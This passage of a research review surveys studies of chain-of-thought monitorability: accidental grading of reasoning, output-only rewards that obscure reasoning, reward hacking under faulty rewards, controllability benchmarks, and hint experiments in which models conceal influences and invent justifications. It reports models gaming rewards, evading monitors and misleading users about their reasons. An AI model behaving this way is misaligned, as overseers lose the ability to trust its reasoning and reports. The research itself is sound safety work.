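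Redwood Research based its main objection on that possibility. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a misaligned goal, such as a wish for power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader had penalized it each time, that would amount to 15 in every million trajectories overall (the review gives a figure ten times as high because of a multiplication error). The model might then learn during training to omit such remarks without otherwise changing its reasoning, and neither of OpenAI's checks would reveal the change.

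OpenAI's comparison of graders is not sensitive enough to rule this out. OpenAI compared the effect of letting graders see the reasoning with the ordinary disagreement between graders given slightly different prompts. If those graders disagreed 3% of the time, the comparison could miss an effect on 1% of scores. Redwood's reviewer guessed that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. An effect on 1% of scores in 1.5% of trajectories would then cover up to 1.5 billion tokens. That could still be more pressure than in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

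OpenAI had also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments to see how much grading it takes to change the text. In all but one, it graded more samples than had been graded for any affected model it had released, and the properties under study did not change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI chose, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a habit of occasionally admitting to bad motives might disappear faster.

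The review estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. It gives a roughly 3% chance that the grading taught the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals or similar matters. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was working on it, because a model that no longer volunteers its motives can still need to write out its steps. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that something was wrong with the model's aims. These estimates rest partly on trust. OpenAI added information at Redwood's request but did not disclose how much computation the training run used, which is commercially sensitive and central to the argument.

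Simple checks can catch errors that affect many samples. Redwood Research suggests inspecting the exact input to the reward code for 100 randomly chosen samples. If 8% of samples expose the reasoning, the inspection has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of missing the fault. If only 0.01% do, it will miss the fault about 99 times in 100. For large-scale testing, developers can change only the reasoning in a stored trajectory and run the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than the usual random variation, the code depends on the reasoning. This test relies on the boundary between channels to identify which text to change.

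### Models whose reasoning no grader reads

These experiments show that some kinds of pressure on the CoT damage monitoring, but not that reasoning stays candid without it. Baker and colleagues compared an agent trained under a penalty with one trained without it, and they observed the second agent's candour only in that model after that amount of training. A longer run, or one with graders that score tone, might have changed the reasoning even if no grader read it.

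The shielding and split-behaviour hypotheses both predict that an agent will stop admitting to cheating once training penalises the admission, so the result does not favour either one.

The accidents have a further limitation, because other influences had always affected the reasoning of the models involved. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The first models in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If they passed on this tendency, every recent Claude model may have it, including any trained without the 8% error. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text that resembles its reasoning in messages to the user, where ordinary grading applies.

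Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks this kind of mixing matters more than the accidents. He guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because training has in effect optimised against the chain of thought. He thinks this probably happened mainly because Claude does not distinguish strongly between its thinking field and its output, so pressure on one would affect the other even if the parser and the reward code worked perfectly. This is an informed guess, but if it is right, fixing the error would leave most of the problem in place.

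Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing direct training on the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's experiments support this warning. They trained models with flawed rewards that depended only on the output, which put no direct pressure on the reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning still flagged only 18% of the reward hacks on average.

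## Training experiments in which only the answer is graded

Rewarding only the answer can still affect the reasoning, because training reinforces whatever reasoning precedes well-rewarded answers and changes the weights that both channels share. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in the title of their study, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Yan and Hewitt cite the study for the concern that developers could lose monitorability just because one model writes both the reasoning and the graded output.

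### Keeping a penalty on the answer away from the reasoning

Suppose the coding agent always takes its leap-year shortcut, so its code always passes the tests and earns one point. Another grader reads only the final report and deducts a point if the report mentions the shortcut. The report mentions it 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when the reasoning doesn't.

Reasoning that mentions the special case then earns 0.4 points on average and reasoning that omits it earns 0.8, so training makes the omission more common, although neither grader has read the reasoning. Each update that teaches the agent to leave the special case out of its reports may also teach it to leave it out of its reasoning.

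One remedy is to use two separate models. The first writes the reasoning, and the second uses it to write the code and the report. Training the second model to write reports changes only that model's weights. But if the first model is still trained on the total reward, it will learn to be silent, because it gets 0.4 for candour and 0.8 for silence.

Another remedy is to apply each reward only to the tokens it concerns. Let T(y) be the reward from the tests and P(y) the penalty on the report. The software keeps the two scores apart and uses them in different updates:

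- for the reasoning tokens: E[ T(y) · ∇log p(c|x) ]
- for the answer tokens: E[ (T(y) − P(y)) · ∇log p(y|x,c) ]

The reasoning now gets one point whether or not it mentions the shortcut. But if a single model writes both the reasoning and the answer, the update for the answer tokens can still change the reasoning, because both depend on the same weights. The two remedies therefore work best together.

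| Arrangement | Does the penalty favour reasoning that leads to silent reports? | Can the penalty change the reasoning through shared weights? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, total reward on all tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Separate models, total reward for both | Yes | No |
| One model, penalty on answer tokens only | No | Yes |
| Separate models, penalty on answer tokens only | No | No |

Even in the last arrangement, the penalty can affect the reasoning indirectly, because the reasoning model's reward depends on what the answering model does with its text. If the penalty makes the answering model less likely to carry out a plan that openly names a special case, such plans will fail the tests more often, and the reasoning model will learn to avoid them.

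Both remedies can also reduce performance. Separate models need more memory, and neither model benefits from what the other learns. Restricting the penalty to answer tokens discards a training signal that could have improved the reasoning. For example, a model penalized for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug could avoid the penalty by checking the dose in its reasoning, but the penalty would no longer reinforce that check. The drop in performance should be small for penalties on wording and larger for penalties on substance.

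Anwar, Bakker and colleagues later used a related technique in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). They apply their reward for predictable output only to the reasoning tokens, and a separate constraint only to the output tokens. The constraint penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

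They tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. The monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the share of honest attempts it wrongly flagged rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also solved 48.6% of the tasks properly, up from 11.2%. Without the constraint, recall reached 54.5%, but the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest attempts. Performance did not fall, but the starting model was unusually bad. The comparison tests the constraint and does not isolate the effect of applying each signal to different tokens.

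### Rewards that favour the wrong answer

A developer who closed both routes would still have a problem if the reward itself were wrong. Yan and Hewitt studied reward misspecification, in which training rewards something other than what the prompt asks for. They trained two copies of each base model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and the other with a faulty one.

| Task | Instruction | What the faulty reward favours | Hack rate after training | Monitorability score |
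|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Judge fairly between two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the response from Gemini to the one from Claude | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters. The copies trained on correct rewards met the definition of hacking in only 5% of cases on average. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the instruction, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output.

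The score is a version of g-mean² that adjusts for hacks the faulty reward did not cause. On the coding task, for instance, gpt-oss-20b hacked 67% of the time after training on the faulty reward and 15% of the time after training on the correct one. The faulty reward therefore accounts for 52 of every 67 hacks, or 78%. A monitor that flags 78% of the hacks receives the maximum detection score. Even with this adjustment, the average score was 0.13 out of 1.

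In the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In the judging task, models rarely discussed a bias towards either company's model in their reasoning. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped a little with length and coding but not with judging, where the reasoning contained almost no sign of bias to detect.

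The length task fits the split-behaviour hypothesis, in which reasoning that looks fine can precede a bad output. But the reasoning still contributed to the overlong answers. When Yan and Hewitt gave it to the original, untrained models, those models exceeded the word limit in 85% to 93% of cases. The reasoning often listed many topics to cover, which led to a long answer without any stated plan to break the rule. An outcome reward would reinforce such a list because it leads to the rewarded output, but a monitor checking for stated intent would miss it.

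Baker and colleagues' coding agent, by contrast, often described its hacks in its chain of thought when training did not penalise it for doing so. The kind of hack may explain the difference. Finding a way to end a program before its tests run takes some reasoning, whereas a model can learn to write more or to prefer one company's responses as a habit, without a plan that would appear in its chain of thought.

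The word "degrades" in Yan and Hewitt's title could mislead. The scores stayed low throughout training while the hack rates rose, so the models learned new misconduct without ever explaining it, rather than becoming less candid about hacks they had explained earlier. The length result also looks worse than it would be in practice, because the monitor could not see the output and a simple word count would catch every violation.

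The faulty rewards contradict the prompts unusually openly, but the failure does not require an explicit contradiction. Yan and Hewitt tested this by removing the word limit from the prompt in the length task. The average score fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19, although it rose for gpt-oss-120b.

### Teaching a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt's models mostly reasoned about what was in their prompts, so the researchers put a description of the reward there. Their method, reward description training, does not require the developer to know about the fault in advance:

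1. During an ordinary training run, the software saves outputs and their rewards for 50 prompts.
2. A language model reads examples from the five prompts with the most varied rewards and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours.
3. The software adds each guess to an untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Training starts again from the base model, with the chosen description in the prompt for half of the attempts.
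5. The software removes the description before updating the weights, so the model learns to write the same kind of reasoning without it.

The reward still depends only on the output, but reasoning that states the true aim now tends to receive a higher reward. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%, and one model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The average monitorability score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The average on a second score, which measures whether the reasoning reveals that the model was trained on a faulty reward, rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

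The models remained nearly as good at earning the faulty reward. Their average hack rate fell from 87% to 79%, mainly because gpt-oss-120b hacked less on the length task. False alarms were the more serious problem. In the judging task, models trained on the correct reward learned to say that they should give equal scores regardless of quality. The monitor often flagged this as misaligned, although the correct reward favoured it.

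A developer might get more from the description than from the second training run. One coding model's reward was described as "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent", which is reason enough to repair it. However, the descriptions need checking. The correct coding reward, used to train another model, was described as favouring code that resembled a reference solution, when it actually required the code to pass every test.

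### When training on answers improves monitorability

Other researchers had noticed that reasoning often becomes easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning, even though the reward doesn't depend on it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this happens. They trained two small models that had already learned to write long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for putting the reasoning in the right format.

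The main test adds a misleading hint to a question. The hint might be a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B, or what looks like leaked grading code. The monitor is told about the hint and judges from the model's response whether the hint influenced the answer. The score, again a form of g-mean², covers only questions where the hint made the wrong answer more common.

The training data came from mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. Instruction-following tasks include constraints that a program can check. The table shows the average gain for the two models on selected science, programming and general-knowledge tests.

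| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column shows the best result in the period, so it probably includes some lucky fluctuations. Still, most of the improvement clearly came early, and instruction-following data helped. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then 600 steps on instruction-following data, its best score was 0.566, compared with 0.420 without instruction-following data. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 0.639 and 0.542.

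Monitorability did not always improve. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it harder to monitor on programming questions and in a test of deliberate underperformance. In experiments with the smaller model on mathematics, training on hard problems gave an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Raising the response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model solved slightly more problems.

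The same training data did not reliably improve both performance and monitorability, and sometimes one improved while the other got worse. For example, training on instruction following alone made the smaller model easier to monitor but substantially worse at other tasks.

Xiong and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation. Monitorability tended to rise as the models' outputs became less varied and as both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, but it correlated negatively with the answer's attention to the reasoning. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to its prompt may mention them more often without relying more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues themselves warn of a "false sense of monitorability".

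To check whether the gains were only a habit of repeating the prompt, the researchers changed the conclusion of a piece of reasoning and measured whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with those of the hint test, which suggests that the gains were more than that habit. The agreement was weaker for the smaller model, especially on general questions.

### Why the results disagree

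The two studies differ mainly in where the influence on the answer comes from. Xiong and colleagues put it in the prompt, where the model can mention it and the monitor can match the words, whereas Yan and Hewitt put it in the reward and kept the prompts identical so that no such match was possible. The findings are compatible, because a model could become better at acknowledging hints while acquiring an unstated preference from a faulty reward. Yan and Hewitt's design is the closer test for detecting misconduct learned in training.

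The rewards also differed. Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so reasoning about the question as stated usually helped. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, a model that reasoned its way to the requested answer and then gave it would have lost reward. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, also studied a conflict between rewards and instructions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model towards certain behaviours, such as choosing risky options, and then instructed it to do the opposite. As training progressed, the model increasingly rationalised breaking the instructions, and its reasoning led a small monitor to approve answers that the monitor had rejected when shown them alone. The same reasoning misled a more capable monitor in at most 2 of about 60 cases. The experiment is more about conflicting aims than the boundary between channels, but it shows that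 a faulty reward can make reasoning misleading as well as uninformative.

The effect of this training also depends on how much a task needs reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports experiments on 40 puzzle-like tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with no previous training of this kind. The researchers cut the reasoning short at successive points to see how much the answer depended on it. They also tested whether another model could work out an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. During training, the answer's dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the other model's ability to work out an answer fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

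Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much as one trained to reason, so the reasoning contributed little. Training on a small set of expert reasoning examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures, and 64 examples were enough for large gains. Rewarding either property also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy, though this deliberately puts optimization pressure on the chain of thought.

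Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same training because they measure different things. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to answer correctly in fewer tokens. The pressure on length also applied to the reasoning, so the training did not grade answers alone. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, while monitorability was mostly preserved except under very heavy compression.

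Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by whether a model's reasoning revealed a biasing influence, which may take only one sentence. They measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helped other models predict the model's answers to similar questions. It can't do this if the model's answers become inconsistent, however open the reasoning is. One model at first predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, as it stated in its reasoning. After training, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

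*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning also often became less faithful during reinforcement learning in models that read images as well as text. Rewarding only correct answers with consistent reasoning did not solve the problem, because the models learned shortcuts.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Xiong and colleagues found gains in models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The largest model in any of these experiments is gpt-oss-120b, for which Yan and Hewitt trained only a small set of added weights. The training was also short, at no more than 800 steps in Yan and Hewitt's runs and 1,200 in the longest run that Xiong and colleagues describe. Most of the gains came in the first 300 steps and some then shrank, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of much longer training on a frontier model. The failures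 under faulty rewards may not carry over unchanged either, but they appeared in all three of Yan and Hewitt's models, including the largest.

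## Tests that compare the two channels in the same model

Training experiments show how a reward changes a model. Researchers can also test how differently a finished model has learned to treat the two channels. They can give it the same instruction for both, or check whether it mentions an influence in one but not the other.

### Following the same instruction in both channels

OpenAI and academic researchers released CoT-Control, a public set of tests for CoT controllability, in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The problems range from graduate-level science questions to software repairs. An instruction might be to use only lowercase letters, to add a given word to every sentence, or to avoid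 a keyword that matters to the problem. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply with the instruction. The test is a stand-in for something harder to measure, since a model that can keep "chromosome" out of its reasoning on request might also be able to keep out a plan to cheat.

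Across the 13 models in the study, the scores for reasoning ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder. When the instructions applied to the answer, the scores ranged from 37.8% to 69.3%, so even the lowest was higher than the best score for reasoning. OpenAI gives a maximum of 15.4% for reasoning, but only for "current" frontier models, which presumably excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

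The models usually understood their instructions. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote, "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already," and then used it four more times. Stronger models also tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning even when told not to, which would make it easy for a monitor to spot an attempt at concealment.

An earlier benchmark, *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap. It paired 300 questions with six kinds of instruction, such as reasoning in a particular language, staying under a word limit or using no commas. It tested six open-weight models twice on the same questions, changing only which part of the output the instruction applied to.

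| Test and model | Followed in reasoning | Followed in answer |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-Control, range across models | 0.1% to 36.1% | 37.8% to 69.3% |
| CoT-Control, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 61.9% |
| ReasonIF, average of six models | 15.6% | 57.3% |
| ReasonIF, Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 78.7% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come second-hand, from a post by the LessWrong user abhayesian.

Even the 15.6% probably overstates how well the models in ReasonIF controlled their reasoning. In 14 of the 52 language tasks, the required language was English, which most models would have used anyway. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limit so that about a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's ordinary reasoning traces would meet it. A model that ignored every instruction but reasoned in English and as briefly as gpt-oss-120b would therefore pass about 8% of the tasks. No model reasoned entirely in capital letters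 or in JSON, a structured data format, although gpt-oss-120b used JSON correctly in 75% of the answers that required it.

### Model size, reasoning length and reinforcement learning

OpenAI found that larger models in two open-weight families controlled their reasoning somewhat better than smaller ones, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR, found the same correlation with size in both CoT-Control and ReasonIF.

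Longer reasoning had the opposite effect, partly because each additional sentence is another chance to slip. A model that follows an instruction in 98% of its sentences would write a 10-sentence text without a slip 82% of the time, but a 200-sentence text less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 15.4% in the main test, but only 0.2% in OpenAI's later reporting for reasoning of 10,000 characters.

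Scores were also lower on harder problems. In ReasonIF, the models followed instructions about their reasoning more often on the question sets they answered more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation remained positive for every model after Kwon and colleagues adjusted for reasoning length, so length alone does not explain it. However, each model's correlation was calculated from only five question sets.

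The most direct evidence about training comes from OpenAI's tests of a version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, at successive stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. This kind of training often makes reasoning longer, which could account for part of the fall.

Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised controllability slightly, by up to four percentage points. Telling them that the test measured their control over their reasoning had a stronger effect. OpenAI also used software to search for prompts that would raise the scores. Some worked on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly disappeared with new kinds of instruction. A model with its own reason to hide something might try harder than these models did, and OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models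 that pursue misaligned goals without being asked to.

### What could explain the gap

One plausible explanation, which Kwon and colleagues suggest, is that developers train the two channels differently. They teach models to follow instructions in their answers and often grade the answers for it, whereas an outcome reward for a mathematics problem does not depend on whether the working is in capital letters. The fall in OLMo's scores supports this explanation, and so does an exception in ReasonIF. DeepSeek-R1 passed every task that required a particular language, and its developers had rewarded it for keeping its reasoning in one language. That reward may not be the reason for the perfect score, but the language requirement is the only instruction in the benchmark for which DeepSeek is known to have trained the reasoning directly on something similar.

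A little more training narrows the gap, as expected if training explains it. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open-weight models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions from ReasonIF. Their average score on CoT-Control, which mostly uses different instructions, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. He concludes that the models already had some latent ability, because so few examples are unlikely to teach a new skill. Kwon and colleagues used a similar number of examples to raise gpt-oss-20b's score on their own benchmark from 11% to 27%, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

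Developers are unlikely to train for controllability on purpose, but rewards can depend on the reasoning by accident, as happened when Anthropic and OpenAI unintentionally graded it. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks that small, inadvertent pressures of this kind could make reasoning more controllable. He points out that CoT-Control scores rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI apparently isn't sure why. His experiments do not show that the fine-tuned models became harder to monitor.

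Two findings count against length as the main cause of the failures, although a chain of thought is usually much longer than an answer and so gives a model more chances to slip. Models follow instructions less readily when they reason in a dedicated channel than when they reason in the answer, and many break the instruction with the first word.

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, examined the first words of the reasoning in Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Both models almost always begin with "Okay", which has a probability of over 99% when there is no instruction. An instruction, such as one to write in capitals, makes compliant openings more likely, but their combined probability is still less than 0.25%. Reasoning that begins in the usual way tends to continue that way.

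When the researchers intervened on the first few tokens and also gave the models examples, average compliance rose from 8% to 49% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 37% for OLMo. Some of the low scores therefore reflect difficulty in starting rather than a general inability to control the text. Training presumably also produced the habit of starting with "Okay", so this explanation is compatible with training shaping the channels differently. For safety, however, a low score is weaker evidence that a model cannot leave something out of its reasoning, because it could do so without changing how it begins.

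The wording of the instructions may also have widened the gap. A request to format "your reasoning" could refer to the hidden chain of thought or to an explanation in the answer. A model that applied the instruction to the wrong text would fail the test even if it could control its chain of thought. For the gpt-oss models, Nishimura-Gasparian replaced the word "reasoning" in ReasonIF's prompts with "analysis channel", as CoT-Control does.

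### Which kinds of control matter for monitoring

A single controllability score combines abilities that would not be equally useful for evading a monitor. Avoiding certain words, for instance, would help more than writing in capitals. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models on eight instructions. Models that were good at adding something to their reasoning also tended to be good at changing its style, with an average correlation of 0.61 among those six tasks. The two tasks that required leaving something out correlated at 0.74 with each other, but at −0.29 on average with the other six. Interventions on the opening words mostly improved addition and style, while their effects on omission varied more.

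They then checked whether the more controllable models were harder to monitor. In one test, a monitor had to identify the physics theorems that a model had used. Models that were better at omission tended to be harder to monitor (correlations with monitorability of −0.55 and −0.37), but models that were better at addition or style tended to be easier to monitor (all six correlations were positive). In a test about moral judgements, models that were better at any kind of control tended to be easier to monitor. These correlations are weak evidence, because there were only twelve models and their scores often clustered near the top or bottom of the scale. Still, they are enough to question the assumption that higher controllability always means worse monitoring, and they support the researchers' advice to report omission separately.

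The comparison between channels is also only limited evidence about the split-behaviour hypothesis. Current models' poor control over their reasoning makes it less likely that they can edit it strategically for a reader. But a model can leave out something it was never inclined to mention without having such control, and tests with hints measure that kind of omission.

### Whether reasoning mentions a hint

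In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known hint experiment in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They used hints such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and Xiong and colleagues later adopted the same kind of hint. The disclosure rate is how often the reasoning mentions the hint when the model has switched to the hinted option.

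On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the shortcut. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Many later studies use the same design.

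In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which appeared at a conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava dispute the usual conclusion that reasoning is unfaithful if it omits an influential hint. They argue that no short text can describe everything that happens in a network, so an account can be incomplete without being false. A model swayed by a professor's opinion might never mention the professor but spend most of its reasoning on the merits of the professor's option. The hint would then have influenced the answer through the written steps.

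They tested this by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, and cₕ the reasoning that it wrote with it. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

- direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when the model is given the hint but keeps its old reasoning. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the model is given the reasoning the hint led to, but not the hint. Suppose the probability is 10% at first, 30% with the hint and the old reasoning, and 45% with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

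Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for the professor hint in every combination of three small models and three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. This indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect. Results for Qwen3-32B, the one reasoning model they tested, were less consistent. Its reasoning carried some of the professor hint's influence on one of two sets of questions. When the answer was in the metadata, the indirect effect was negative, which means the reasoning reduced the hint's influence.

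They also generated many responses to each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the probability reached nearly 90% with 16 responses when the hint came from a professor, which suggests that the model could disclose the influence but often didn't. With metadata hints and visual markers, generating more responses made little difference in the small models. This part of the study relied on a language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned a hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

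The objection is a good reason not to treat disclosure rates as measures of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on monitoring. A monitor has to infer the professor's influence from reasoning that never mentions a professor. It also reads only the reasoning that preceded the actual answer, so a mention that would have appeared in another attempt doesn't help it. Yan and Hewitt's overlong answers posed the same problem.

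### When the reasoning admits an influence and the answer omits it

Most hint experiments examine only the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) checked the reasoning and the answer separately in 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 questions that came with six kinds of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion, a grading key and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched both channels for keywords connected with the hint.

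| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

A monitor that searched only the answers would have found 3,450 mentions of the hint, while one that searched only the reasoning would have found 9,222. Searching the answers as well as the reasoning would have added 48 mentions. If mentions in the two channels had been unrelated, Young would have expected 422 mentions in the answer alone. For every case in which only the answer mentioned the hint, there were 121 in which only the reasoning did.

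The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned a hint, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases. Results also varied by type of hint. When models followed a professor's hint, both the reasoning and the answer mentioned it in 58.8% of cases. When they used an answer from unauthorised access, the reasoning alone mentioned it in 62.7% of cases.

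Models that were more open about a hint were not less likely to follow it. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, reports that hints changed the answers of Qwen3.5-27B most often, at 44.6% on average, and those of MiniMax-M2.5 least often, at 20.2%. Qwen3.5-27B was also the most likely to repeat in its answer what it had admitted in its reasoning, while MiniMax-M2.5 admitted it only in its reasoning in 84.6% of cases.

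In the models with the largest gaps, most of the answers that omitted the hint were a single letter, such as "C", with no explanation. Much of the variation between models may therefore reflect how much they explain in their answers, so these counts do not show that models hide hints from users.

Keyword searches can also produce false matches in the reasoning, which typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens. The keywords for some hints were ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model might use for other reasons. False matches cannot explain the whole gap, because it was also large for a hint with keywords such as "stolen" and "unauthorized", which rarely appear by chance in an answer to an exam question. About 6.5% of the responses reached a length limit, which may have cut off some answers, but Young estimates that this changed the overall rate by no more than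 about three percentage points.

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8% of cases in this study, compared with 25% and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because the keyword matching was generous. It counts a keyword even in a passage that rejects the hint or merely repeats the prompt. Young's definition of influence also includes cases in which the model would have made the same mistake without the hint, and some of the 1,236 cases without any mention may be of this kind.

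Stronger evidence of misleading answers comes from cases where the model did explain its choice. Young read more than 60 responses. In one, to a question about diabetes and catheters, DeepSeek-R1 recognised in its reasoning that high blood sugar supported option B, but followed the hint and chose D. It then justified D in its answer with a physiological argument absent from its reasoning. Step-3.5-Flash attributed the same choice to "the given information" and did not mention that the hint claimed unauthorised access. In another case, gpt-oss-120b wrote that it would leave a statement out "to avoid confusion". Young interprets this as a plan to suppress information, but it could equally describe ordinary editing. There is no count of such cases, so their frequency is unknown.

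Young conjectures that training on outcomes teaches models to use whatever helps in their reasoning and to present a clean answer. That agrees with the shielding hypothesis, but the study did not compare models with different training. A model that treated its reasoning as private could produce the same results.

### Asking a model to explain its answer

A user who cannot see the reasoning might ask the model why it gave an answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well this works in cases where they knew what had shaped the answer. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Einstein almost always appeared. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave Einstein out and either an extreme reason (hatred of humans)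 or a plausible one (the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups). They then asked the model why Einstein was not on the list.

| Model | Left the item out, extreme reason | Disclosed the reason | Left the item out, plausible reason | Disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

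The models clearly used the text in their reasoning channel, since the item had appeared in over 99% of lists before. They were much less likely to disclose an embarrassing reason than a respectable one, and often invented a different reason, such as wanting a more diverse list. Internal activity that the researchers associate with deception and flattery was also strong during these explanations, though this does not establish that the models intended to deceive.

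Some of the rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, which equals the total number of lists, including those that still contained the item and so gave the model no omission to explain. If the disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 includes those lists, the rate among lists that left out the item could be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, though still only 7% for extreme ones.

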